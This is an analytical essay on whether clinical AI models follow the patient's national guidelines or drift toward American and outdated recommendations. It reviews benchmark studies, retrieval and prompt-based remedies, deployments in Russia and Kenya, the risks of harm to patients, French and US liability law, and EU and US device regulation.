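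DriftMedQA tests how models handle changing guidelines, which is a slightly different problem but often a relevant one. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pairs 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with conflicting "outdated" versions, made, for example, by changing a threshold or a drug. Seven models, now old, judged whether to endorse the advice in 4,290 patient scenarios based on both versions. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. All the models sometimes endorsed both of two incompatible versions.

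Wu and colleagues think that models learn advice from different periods and treat all of it as equally valid. That may well be true, but the researchers invented the altered versions, so a model that accepted one wasn't necessarily reproducing a real former rule. It may have agreed too readily with whatever the scenario proposed, as some models did on the Brazilian true-or-false test.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to recommendations. Even when given the new text, all 14 recognised a revision more often than they fully applied it. The gap was 20.1 percentage points for the strongest model.

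A doctor who knows only the current local rule can't easily tell outdated local advice from foreign advice, since both can be fluent and may cite real studies. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the European Association of Urology, whose 2024 guideline suggested considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer (cancer of the urinary tract lining). The 2025 edition dropped the drug after its American approval for that cancer was withdrawn. If a model still recommends it, a European doctor might suspect an American bias, when the model is repeating old European advice.

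Outdated training text and a bias toward American guidance can also combine, because an update to a small country's guideline adds little text for a model to learn from. Mistakes caused by outdated text should cluster on rules that changed recently, while those caused by the American bias should also appear on rules that have differed between countries for years. Training a new model on more recent text may fix many of the outdated answers, but it won't remove the American ones if American guidance dominates the newer text just as much.

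## Does giving the model the local guideline solve the problem?

In Epstein's Australian test, models usually corrected a wrong answer once they were given the relevant rule. That suggests a clinic or software company could correct many such errors without changing the model, by changing the text it receives with the question. The options are to name the country, name the guideline, let the model search the web, connect it to a library of chosen documents, or paste in the guideline itself. Each successive option leaves the model less to remember or find. No study has tried all five on the same questions, so the evidence for this order comes mostly from the brain-scan study and Google's regional test.

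### Naming the country or the guideline

Software could use the clinic's address to add the patient's country to each question with almost no effort. But the country's name adds no medical information, so it can only help the model apply rules it learned in training. The models in Google's regional test often missed the International recommendation even though every question named the country.

Naming a guideline gives the model a more precise hint, but the brain-scan study showed that this has the same limit. The doctor also has to know which guideline applies, and a doctor who knows that may not need much help.

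### Letting the model search the web

With web search, the model writes queries, a search engine returns pages or extracts, and the software adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Bazerbachi and colleagues turned on web search on the ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek websites and repeated the questions that named a guideline. In a separate test, they attached the full guideline as a PDF. The table shows how often each model then followed the non-American guidelines correctly.

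| Model | Guideline named | Named, with web search | Named, with full text attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Large | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |

Search more than doubled the scores of GPT-o3 and Mistral Large. DeepSeek R1 rose from 9 to 15 correct answers out of 30, which Bazerbachi and colleagues don't count as a clear improvement, and it did slightly worse than before on the American guidelines. Something other than search may have caused some of these changes. The researchers asked the original questions through the developers' programming interfaces but tested search on the public websites, which may add their own instructions.

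Google's result was much weaker. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that search raised agreement with the International edition by 4.2 percentage points on average and lowered agreement with the US edition by 0.4 points.

The difference between the studies probably comes largely from what the models were looking for. A model that has the name of a French guideline can search for it. Google's models had only a patient and a country, and their instructions asked for searches that would help confirm the diagnosis or choose the best management. They weren't told to look for local guidance. They also had to write all their queries at once, received the top two results for each, and couldn't search again after reading them. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that a single round of searching can miss recent revisions or return American and older pages. An assistant that keeps searching until it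 finds the national guideline might do considerably better than 4.2 points, but we can't know from this test.

### Retrieval from a chosen library

A hospital that doesn't trust the open web can choose the model's source documents itself. In a typical retrieval system, software cuts the documents into short passages, finds those closest to the question in wording or meaning, and gives them to the model. Google's researchers used a simpler method, giving the model a list of 354 topic titles from the US edition of *BMJ Best Practice*. The model selected up to five that seemed relevant to the patient and received those topics in full.

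The test used 3,200 American cases, so the results measure how well retrieval works in general, not how well it handles differences between countries. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right topic in 97.3% of cases about treatment, 88.8% of cases about which tests to order, and 88.0% of cases about complications. When the patient had no diagnosis yet, it picked the right topic in only 56.1% of cases.

Finding the right guideline is harder when the diagnosis is unknown. A doctor who asks how to treat gout has practically named the guideline, but a patient who is tired and losing weight could fall under dozens of them, and the model has to guess the diagnosis before it can look anything up. Many national rules apply before diagnosis, covering whom to test and which scan to order. Sometimes a suspicion is enough to find the right document, as with a suspected stroke, but a retrieval system that works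 well for prescriptions may still fail often for patients with vague symptoms.

When the researchers raised the retrieval limit from one title to nine, the model found the right topic more often, but that topic's average share of the retrieved documents fell from 58.3% to 19.2%. The plans hardly improved beyond a limit of three titles.

### Short excerpts beat whole documents

After finding the right document, the model has to find the right rule inside it. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared full topics with condensed excerpts, such as a decision tree covering only the treatment of one disease. They also gave the model the correct topic directly, so it did not have to search. The table shows the weakest and strongest of their seven models on the American cases.

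| What the model received with the patient's details | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Web search results | 71.9% | 83.4% |
| Full topics that it chose | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Excerpts that it chose | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The correct topic in full | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The correct excerpt | 86.1% | 96.2% |

The weaker model did better with the correct excerpt than the stronger model did without any excerpt. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore gain more from a well-organised set of guidelines than from a more expensive model.

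A full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and the model can apply a rule meant for someone else. One test patient had back pain with measurable foot weakness, for which the guideline recommends an immediate MRI scan. When given the excerpt, Gemini 3.8 Flash ordered the scan in most attempts. When given the full topic, it usually postponed or declined the scan because it applied the rule for people who have had uncomplicated back pain for less than six weeks.

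Excerpts can also leave out something important. For a patient with Crohn's disease and a draining fistula (an abnormal channel from the bowel to the skin), the model had only the excerpt on investigations. It ordered every required test but left out the recommended antibiotics, which appeared only in the treatment section. When it had the full topic, it included them.

The test may exaggerate the advantage of excerpts. Google's researchers used the same condensed sections to generate the test patients, so the correct excerpt was likely to contain the exact point a question was about. A hospital that condensed its own guidelines couldn't anticipate its patients this way. Preparing good excerpts also takes work, and any mistake in an excerpt could affect every patient it applies to.

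### When the model has the right text

Attaching the full guideline text was about as close as the brain-scan study came to a solution, as the last column of the table shows. Across American and non-American guidelines, GPT-o3 then answered 95.0% of questions correctly, DeepSeek R1 90.0% and Mistral Large 86.7%. According to the paper's abstract, all three scored above 90%, but in its results only GPT-o3 did.

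Some of the American advantage may have remained. The three models together got 86 of 90 questions right with American guidelines attached and 77 of 90 with the other guidelines. Each model did better with the American ones, though none of the three differences was statistically significant. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest that the websites may have converted the PDFs into text badly, or that the models had trouble finding one recommendation in a long document. Neither explanation obviously accounts for a difference between countries. Models may more easily find a rule they partly learned in training, but the study didn't test this.

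In Google's regional test, putting the matching edition in the prompt raised agreement on the International cases by 18.9 points, more than four times the gain from search. The gap between US and International cases fell from 11.1 points to 5.4, but average agreement still reached only 77.0% on the International cases and 82.4% on the US ones.

A small gap doesn't necessarily mean the problem is solved. Search had already reduced the gap to about 6.5 points, nearly as small as with the matching edition, but agreement on the International cases was still roughly 62%. A developer who reported only the gap could make a weak remedy look almost as good as a strong one.

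The brain-scan models probably scored higher because their task was easier. They only had to choose which scan to perform, while Google's models had to write a whole management plan and apply a threshold or drug choice correctly within it. Google's researchers also supplied the matching edition only in full. Excerpts worked better on the American cases, so they might also raise the 77.0% score, but nobody has tried them on the regional cases.

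### The wrong guideline is worse than none

Bergamaschi and colleagues also gave the models the wrong region's edition of the guideline. For all seven models, agreement fell below its level without any guideline, on both US and International cases. The same happened when they supplied an old US edition instead of the current one.

If the 46-year-old woman with diabetes from the earlier example lives in Britain and the software supplies the US guideline, the model will probably recommend a statin. Without any document, it might have applied the British threshold from its training.

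Supplying the local guideline works because models tend to follow text in the prompt even when it conflicts with their training. This lets a French protocol override an American default, but it also lets an American document override what the model learned about France. The more reliably a model follows the supplied text, the more its answer depends on whoever chose that text.

This was a harsh test, though, because the instructions called the supplied document "the relevant clinical guideline" even when it was the wrong edition. The models might have detected the mismatch if the instructions had asked them to check the document's country and date first. This would be simple to test, and the result would matter to anyone building a system that supplies guidelines to a model.

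A clinic's model could end up with the wrong guideline without anyone making an obvious mistake. A company might sell the same library of American guidelines in several countries, or an outdated PDF might stay in a shared folder. The error would recur for every patient to whom the rule applied, and it would be hard to spot because the answer could quote a real guideline accurately.

### A Russian system without Russian guidelines

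*Hallucinations of large language models in clinical urology* (Shaderkin and Shaderkina, 2026) compared a system built for urologists in Russia with 18 models that answered without its document library. The system runs on a laptop and combines the model Qwen3-80B with 17,947 documents, which it can search in Russian and English. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers to 120 real patient questions by comparing them with a urologist's replies. The system averaged 4.83 out of 5 for accuracy. The best model without the library, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 4.09, and Qwen3-80B on its own averaged 3.26.

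The library contains guidelines from the European Association of Urology and the American Urological Association, along with textbooks, systematic reviews, thousands of research papers and 1,245 articles from a Russian urology journal. The paper lists no Russian national guidelines among the library's sources. A layer based on Russia's official register of medicines was still being prepared.

The system therefore can't reliably tell a doctor in Moscow what the Russian guideline recommends. This does no harm where Russian and European guidance agree, which may be often. Where they differ, the system could give a fully cited European or American recommendation, although Russian law requires care "on the basis of" clinical guidelines. The high accuracy score is some evidence that such conflicts aren't frequent, since the reference answers came from a practising urologist. But one doctor's replies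 to patients may differ from the national protocol, and the study didn't single out cases where guidelines differ.

The comparison is also less fair than the scores suggest, because Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the two kinds of answers by different criteria. It graded the ordinary models' answers as replies to patients and the retrieval system's answers as documents for doctors. For this reason, Shaderkin and Shaderkina compare the two only on accuracy and safety, but even an answer's scores on those could depend on which of these it was graded as. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the 18 models.

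In a second test, on 115 specific facts such as doses and thresholds, the retrieval system reproduced 71.3% and the ordinary models 35.5% on average. The retrieval system had an obvious advantage because the researchers took the correct answers, which a urologist checked, from its own library. Surprisingly, it still missed over a quarter of the facts. Retrieval seems to have improved the answers a great deal, but we can't tell from this study exactly how much.

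### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a more local system with many thousands of patients. The system, AI Consult, reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means a possible serious problem, and the clinician has to look at it before continuing but can ignore the advice. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship.

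Penda adapted the assistant to Kenya mainly through its prompt. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe a prompt containing a summary of relevant guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and examples of what should trigger each colour. Staff then adjusted the prompt so that the assistant stopped calling for tests the clinics couldn't do. The underlying model was ordinary GPT-4o. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which covers an earlier version, reports that Penda's clinical team tested the model locally but that the model had not been specifically trained on Kenyan patient data.

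A fixed summary avoids the retrieval problem because the same guidance is present for every patient. It also makes answers faster. AI Consult responded in under three seconds on average, while the Russian system took 98 seconds. But a summary covers only the rules someone chose to include, and the model has to rely on its training for everything else.

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 patient visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Only 29 of the 108 reviewers were from Kenya, so the ratings probably reflect general medical quality more than agreement with Kenyan protocols.

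In a later randomised trial with Kenyan reviewers, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), 103 clinical officers worked either with or without AI Consult, which was instructed to follow Kenya's national treatment guidelines. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as coming back with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, though it could easily have missed a modest one.

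Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed the records and rated the AI group's treatment plans more highly. Of 1,000 red alerts, they judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This is encouraging evidence that the advice suited Kenyan practice. But clinicians fully followed it in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%, and the physicians thought most of the clinicians' decisions about the alerts were unjustified. On narrower measures, such as whether patients received the right antibiotics, Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups.

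Both studies compared AI Consult with no AI, so neither can show whether the local instructions made any difference. An unadapted GPT-4o might have done just as well, or much worse. Neither study reports how often the advice agreed with Kenya's guidelines.

In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees, which use no AI, into its record software to remind clinicians of the recommended steps for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to national guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other efforts to improve quality at the same time. The reminders covered too few situations to support everything a clinician does, so Penda turned to a language model. But for a small number of rules known to differ between countries, a fixed reminder may be more dependable than a model that has to find and apply the rule each time.

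Penda could test how its local instructions affect the model's advice without putting patients at risk. AI Consult has a "shadow mode", in which the model analyses a visit and the software stores the advice without showing it to the clinician. Penda could run the same visits through the model with and without the guideline summary, then ask Kenyan physicians to compare both sets of advice with the national guidelines.

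## When does contradicting the national protocol do harm, and when might it be right?

A model's answer that contradicts the national protocol harms a patient only if someone acts on it and the protocol's recommendation would have been better for that patient. How likely that is depends on the kind of rule and on who reads the answer.

### How a patient could come to harm

Suppose a country has dropped an antibiotic as its first choice for bladder infections because a third of the bacteria that cause them there now resist it. A neighbouring country with little resistance still recommends it. If a model gives the neighbour's advice to patients in the first country, about one in three gets a drug that probably won't work. Most of them will come back for a different drug after a few more days of pain, but in some the infection will reach the kidneys.

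A wrong dose is harder to notice. Some models in Epstein's Australian test recommended another country's antibiotic dose for children's ear infections. If such a dose is too low, the child may improve for a while and then relapse, and the doctor could easily blame the infection rather than the dose.

When an AI recommends a test or drug that isn't available, somebody usually finds out by trying to order it, so the harm is mainly delay. Penda Health's staff in Kenya had to adjust their assistant's prompt because it kept recommending tests that the clinics couldn't do. A clinician who followed that advice might send a patient across Nairobi for a test when the local protocol was to start treatment based on symptoms alone.

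If a doctor prescribes a drug under another country's criteria, the patient may find at the pharmacy that the subsidy doesn't apply and leave without the drug. Mistakes about vaccine eligibility are harder to notice. A patient wrongly told that she is too young for a free vaccine has no symptoms to make her ask again, and any harm may come years later.

The stroke example shows how a foreign answer could disrupt a care pathway. Bazerbachi and colleagues point out that countries' imaging rules balance radiation, cost, diagnostic yield and time to treatment differently. If a junior doctor in a French hospital sends a patient to CT on a model's advice, the stroke team may be waiting at the MRI scanner and then have to scan the patient again or decide with less information. But CT does rule out bleeding, and in the Swiss trial MRI delayed the clot-dissolving drug by about 21 minutes, so the foreign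 answer might not harm this patient and could even get them treated sooner.

### Who can catch the mistake

Patients can't order their own MRI scans, and in many countries they can't buy antibiotics without a prescription, so a professional normally has to agree before they can act on foreign advice about either. But patients decide by themselves whether to go to an emergency room, attend a screening appointment or keep taking a drug, and nobody reviews a decision to stay at home. Patients are also less likely than doctors to know that a national protocol exists.

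Clinicians know local practice and have colleagues, pharmacists and prescribing software to catch mistakes. But they are most likely to consult a model when they don't know the answer, which is also when they are least able to spot one based on another country's protocol.

Bergamaschi and colleagues also tested how the nine primary care physicians in their study responded to a model's advice. Each of the 200 American cases went to one physician. Immediately after submitting each plan, the physician saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan. The model had searched the web and merged four drafts into each recommendation. The table shows how many plans fully matched the guidance.

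| Type of case | Number of cases | Physician alone | Physician with AI | Plan left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday primary care | 95 | 61% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Emergency or hospital care | 52 | 52% | 73% | 13.5% |
| Specialist care | 53 | 30.2% | 60.4% | 7.5% |
| All cases | 200 | 50.5% | 70.0% | 16.0% |

The physicians' 50.5% is low partly because of the unfamiliar cases and their brief notes. The unfamiliar cases account for only about ten points, since the physicians scored 61% on everyday primary care. Notes lost the top mark for leaving out routine monitoring, which a busy physician may not write down. Physicians also spread tests over several visits and save referrals for patients who need them, while a model can list every test with no extra work. The study can't separate brevity from real gaps in knowledge.

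The rise to 70.0% has similar problems. The physicians got a second look at each case, and no comparison group revised its plans without AI. Some of the improvement may just reflect longer notes. Still, 51 plans improved by at least one grade and only six got worse, so the advice did little harm by this measure.

The physicians' readiness to change their plans matters more for national protocols. They left only four of the 53 specialist plans unchanged. The changes usually helped in this study because the model's advice and the answer key were both based largely on American medicine. If British doctors were equally receptive to a model that defaulted to American thresholds, their agreement with British guidance could fall. They would still reject some advice, as one physician in the study did when advised to start thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. Google could repeat the study with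 British doctors and the International cases to see how much foreign advice they accept.

### Has anyone been hurt?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a health service asks a model 100,000 questions. Local and foreign guidelines differ on 5% of them, and the model gives the foreign answer to 40% of those. Doctors act on half of these foreign answers, and one in 20 of the patients affected is harmed. That makes 50 harmed patients, or one for every 2,000 questions.

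The tests built on conflicting guidelines mostly estimate the second figure, how often the model gives the foreign answer. Their patients were fictitious, so nobody could have been injured. Bazerbachi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement with guidelines rather than patient outcomes, and call for trials that compare outcomes by the country the guideline came from.

Outcome data are scarce across the field. Kaul and Khurshid started from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 nominally involved treatment. About 89% of those treated guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable tests of treatment that used real patients' outcomes.

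One published account, *Large language models in ophthalmology* (Mohamed Naleer and Mohamed Naleer, 2026), comes close to describing an incident. It describes a doctor in a busy British glaucoma clinic who used GPT-4 to draft a letter about a patient's target eye pressure. The letter gave a treatment threshold two points below NICE's, and the doctor sent it unchecked. The paper calls this "not a hypothetical" but gives no date, hospital or source and mentions no injury. It also doesn't explain where the threshold came from, so the figure could have been foreign, outdated or invented.

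Harm of this kind would be hard to find even if it were common. The hypothetical woman in Hanover had a 12% risk of a major fracture within ten years, so about 88 of 100 women like her would avoid one without treatment, and a drug would prevent fractures in only some of the other 12. If she breaks her hip in 2033, her doctor is unlikely to connect it with a model's advice to wait.

Doctors may also have no clear way to report problems with some AI tools. *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), a working draft by France's health authority (HAS) and data protection authority (CNIL), notes that doctors must report serious incidents involving medical devices. For AI that is neither a medical device nor "high-risk" under European law, it says the reporting route still needs clarifying. A lack of incident reports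 would therefore be weak evidence that no one has been hurt.

### The doctor's liability in France

Under Article L. 1142-1 of the French public health code, doctors are generally liable for the consequences of their care only if they were at fault. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, treats a mistake as a fault if the doctor disregarded the established science of the time or misread the symptoms, judged by that science. A late or wrong diagnosis leads to compensation only if it may have deprived the patient of a chance of a better outcome.

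National guidelines help define what counts as established science. The Conseil d'État (2005), France's highest administrative court, upheld a disciplinary penalty against a doctor who had not prescribed the cervical cancer screening that national guidance then recommended every three years for women aged 25 to 65. The penalty barred him from treating publicly insured patients for four months, with one month suspended. He had also billed for ultrasound scans with no medical justification, so we can't tell what penalty he would have received for the missed screening alone. But a doctor who adopted a longer screening interval because an AI model had drawn it from a foreign guideline could face the same complaint.

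The court explained the link in a later case, reproduced in AP-HP's *Conseil d'Etat, 27 avril 2011, n°334396* (2011). Doctors have a duty to give care based on established science, and HAS's guidelines are one place where that science is set out. The guidelines therefore affect doctors enough for a court to review them.

Bazerbachi and colleagues describe the French standard as what a reasonable clinician working in France would do, but the rulings refer to science instead of local custom. A court may therefore be slightly more likely to accept a doctor's decision to follow a good foreign guideline. This is a guess, because none of the rulings concerned a foreign guideline or AI.

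A doctor can also be ahead of the guideline. According to AP-HP's *Cour de cassation, 5 avril 2018, n° 17-15620* (2018), a clinician may defend past care by showing that it agrees with recommendations issued afterwards. Court-appointed medical experts then consider those recommendations when judging whether the care was appropriate.

Renner and colleagues write that France has no special liability regime for health professionals who use AI, and that the doctor remains fully responsible. They also recommend that doctors record decisions that depart from the AI's advice, with their reasons where necessary. If a model contradicts HAS, a doctor in Lille may therefore have to explain her decision whichever of the two she follows.

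### The American restatement

Malpractice in the United States is mainly a matter of state law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements" of such law, which state courts can adopt or ignore. Its restatement of medical malpractice dates from 2024.

Section 5 defines reasonable care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, as quoted in Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025). Customary practice informs this standard but doesn't settle it, according to UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1*. A jury can sometimes find that what most doctors do isn't good enough. But *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* warns physicians that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

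Under Section 6(b), evidence that a doctor complied with a "relevant and authoritative practice guideline" may be enough to show that the care was acceptable. In *A BRIDGE TOO FAR*, Stewart and Peck (2025), who both took part in consultations on the restatement, object that this helps doctors but not patients, who would still need an expert witness to introduce the same guideline against a doctor. They argue that no court has ever treated a guideline as the standard of care. They also think too many guidelines conflict with one another or reflect their authors' interests.

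A model that favours American guidelines poses less legal risk to a doctor in Ohio, since its advice will often match a guideline that an American court would recognise. A doctor in Ohio who followed a French guideline would first have to persuade the court that it was relevant. A French doctor who followed an American guideline would have the same problem in a French court, and the tests suggest that models err towards American guidelines more often than away from them.

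### When the national protocol is the worse guide

A national protocol can be out of date. In a decision about a 2012 autism guideline, the Conseil d'État held that HAS must keep its guidelines current, and must withdraw or attach a warning to any obsolete guideline that could lead professionals into error. The court didn't find the disputed passage clearly wrong, but its decision to set out these duties suggests that old guidelines sometimes stay in circulation.

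A national protocol can also rest on weak evidence or a flawed process. According to a later parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, HAS itself rates the evidence for all autism interventions, including those it recommends, as very low. In the 2011 case, the court ordered HAS to withdraw its guideline on drugs for type 2 diabetes, in circulation since November 2006. HAS could produce declarations of interest for only 23 of the 27 panel members. The court didn't rule that the medical advice was wrong, but a doctor who preferred a foreign diabetes guideline during those years would have had a reasonable argument.

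Kaul and Khurshid object more generally that guidelines set generic standards, and a good treatment for the average patient may be a bad one for a particular patient. Their example is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure, swollen feet and low potassium, who often missed her pills. Her diltiazem was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to treat it was lowering her potassium further. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified her medication schedule. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from medical literature, proposed a plan it called "guideline-directed" that increased the furosemide.

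Doctors often depart from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies from 2003 and 2012 that found only about 55% to 60% agreement with guidelines in ordinary practice. Some departures come from ignorance or outdated training. But Kaul and Khurshid also cite a study in which physicians seemed to follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives. They suggest that physicians may take a more personal approach when they care most, although doctors may also be more casual with family.

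HAS accepts much of this. Its *Élaboration de recommandations de bonne pratique* (2020) describes guidelines as a synthesis of the science at a given time that doesn't excuse professionals from using their judgment.

I think these objections show that a national protocol is fallible, but they give little support to a model that falls back on American rules. An American guideline can also be outdated, and it is just as generic. The 87-year-old needed someone to notice that one drug was causing the need for another, and switching to another country's heart failure guideline wouldn't have revealed that. When a doctor has a good reason to depart from a protocol, it concerns the patient or newer evidence. A model that departs from the French rule because it failed to recall it has no such reason, even if its answer happens to be better.

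Advice that contradicts the national protocol will sometimes be better. Bazerbachi and colleagues acknowledge that an American recommendation might in theory give a patient a better result than strict adherence to a local guideline. They cite Penda's assistant as a sign that advice can benefit patients even when it departs from local guidelines. The Penda study is weak support for this because it didn't report how often the assistant's advice agreed with Kenyan guidelines.

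### Recommending a departure openly

A model could be allowed to depart from the national protocol as long as it states what the protocol recommends and why this patient might need something else. French doctors already have to do something similar. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les recommandations de la HAS n'ont pas à être opposables*, Agnès Buzyn, then president of HAS, argued that its guidelines should not be binding, but that doctors should know them and be able to explain any departure. She said the legal risk comes when they can't. In the same article, the head of a general practitioners' union warned that a doctor who blindly applied an outdated recommendation could also be sued.

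This approach would suit the British woman with diabetes. A model could tell her doctor that NICE recommends routinely offering a statin from a ten-year risk of 10%, that her risk is 4.5%, and that American guidance recommends offering one because of her age and diabetes. The two of them could then discuss whether a small reduction in risk is worth taking a daily pill. If the model only recommended the statin, neither would learn that there was a choice.

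For the bladder infection, the neighbouring country's preference for an antibiotic is a bad reason to contradict the national protocol, since the local panel rejected that drug because of local resistance. A useful reason has to address why the two countries' guidelines differ. A trial published since the local panel last met would qualify, as would an allergy to the recommended drug.

The larger difficulty is that a model can't openly depart from a protocol it doesn't know. Models often fail to recall local rules, and misstating the national protocol and then arguing persuasively against it would be worse than simply giving an answer based on another country's guidelines. Models can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, as GPT-4.1 did in the bone cancer case. So I would trust a model that openly disagreed with the protocol only if the software had given it the current local text and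 the doctor could see the passage.

A model should be more cautious with patients who are using it without a clinician. A patient given two recommendations may choose the more convenient one, whereas a doctor can weigh both against the patient's records. If a patient is deciding whether to stop a tuberculosis drug, the model should give the local advice and suggest raising any doubts with a clinician.

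### Rules with only one right answer

All of this applies to medical disagreements, in which two competent panels can recommend different things for the same patient. It doesn't apply to a question such as whether a patient qualifies for a subsidised prescription in Australia, because the answer depends on the current Australian schedule, not on an American insurer's criteria. The same is true of billing codes and of the confirmatory test that French law requires before doctors declare brain death. Doctors are still bound by such rules even if a model advises that they are unwise and should be broken.

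Many questions mix the two kinds. "Should this patient have the shingles vaccine?" could mean "Would it benefit her?" or "Will the national programme pay for it?" Foreign evidence may help answer the first question, but the second depends entirely on the local schedule. A model should answer them separately, because a patient who would benefit from a vaccine but doesn't qualify for a free one may still want to buy it.

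## Do current rules for medical AI test agreement with national protocols?

The main rules a company must satisfy before selling clinical software are those for medical devices, which concern whether a product is safe and does what its manufacturer says. In the European Union, the United States, Britain and Australia, these rules include no general requirement to show that a product's answers match the guidelines of the patient's country. A company may still have to show this if it claims that its product follows a particular guideline, or if an assessor or a hospital asks.

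### Regulators test what the manufacturer claims

Device regulators start from the intended purpose that a manufacturer declares for its product. In Britain, this covers the official claims about what a device does, who uses it, in what clinical context, and how its output should influence decisions, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. The MHRA (Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency) regulates devices in the UK, and the AI Airlock is its programme for trying out rules on real products. The intended purpose determines whether a product is a medical device and, if so, its risk class, from I (the lowest) to III. The risk class determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs.

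A company selling an osteoporosis assistant in Germany could declare either that the product supports decisions about treatment or that it applies the German DVO guideline. With the first claim, the company could rely on good trials and American thresholds, and the assistant could advise the doctor of the woman in Hanover to wait and still pass every test. With the second, the company would have to prove that the assistant applies the German threshold. The second product would be more useful to a German doctor, but the first claim is easier to support because it is vaguer.

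Language models fit this approach badly, because a manufacturer's intentions don't fully determine what a model writes. A product sold for summarising notes may still answer a question about which scan to order. The MHRA workshop report also points out that the risk classes have historically focused on physical harm, while software often does harm indirectly.

### One European approval, many national guidelines

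Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher. Before it can be sold, it must be examined by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The manufacturer must supply a clinical evaluation, which collects and assesses clinical data to show that the device is safe and performs as intended.

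The regulation requires a device's benefits and risks to be judged against the "state of the art" in medicine, which roughly means what doctors currently accept as good practice. This standard isn't tied to any one member state. A manufacturer can cite professional guidelines as evidence that its software's output is clinically meaningful, and a respected American guideline could serve as well as a French one. An assessor who knows that French hospitals prefer MRI for stroke might object, but the regulation doesn't require assessors to check whether the software's output agrees with national practice.

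Article 24 prevents member states from restricting the sale of a compliant device, but Article 1 leaves the organisation, delivery and financing of care to national law. France therefore can't keep a compliant stroke assistant off its market just because HAS prefers a different scanner, though French doctors remain responsible for choosing the scanner.

National authorities can act against a device that poses an unacceptable risk. They would find it hard to argue that an assistant poses such a risk by recommending CT rather than MRI, since the evidence for MRI is unsettled. They could argue it more easily if an assistant told French doctors to skip the legally required test for brain death.

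The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring tests against national protocols. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or part of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it. A strict regulator could read this as requiring French test cases for a product sold in France.

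But Article 10 is about data, and a test can use data from French patients and still grade the answers against American protocols. The duty also applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", so a manufacturer that declares a vague purpose may have less to prove.

As of late 2026, these duties also do not apply to medical devices. The act, adopted in 2024, originally required AI in devices to comply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028. The next month it also proposed that most of the high-risk duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices.

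### American software that relays guidelines

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, but some software that relays guidelines needs no device review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on how it interprets this exemption, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

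To qualify, software has to meet four conditions, which the law firms Cooley and Faegre Drinker (2026) set out:

- It doesn't process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
- It displays or analyses information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical studies and clinical practice guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
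- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The second condition refers to guidelines but does not specify whose. The training provider CITI Program lists order sets aligned to guidelines and software that matches patients' records to guidelines as examples that usually satisfy the third condition. The FDA is therefore unlikely to examine many of the products for which the choice of guideline matters most.

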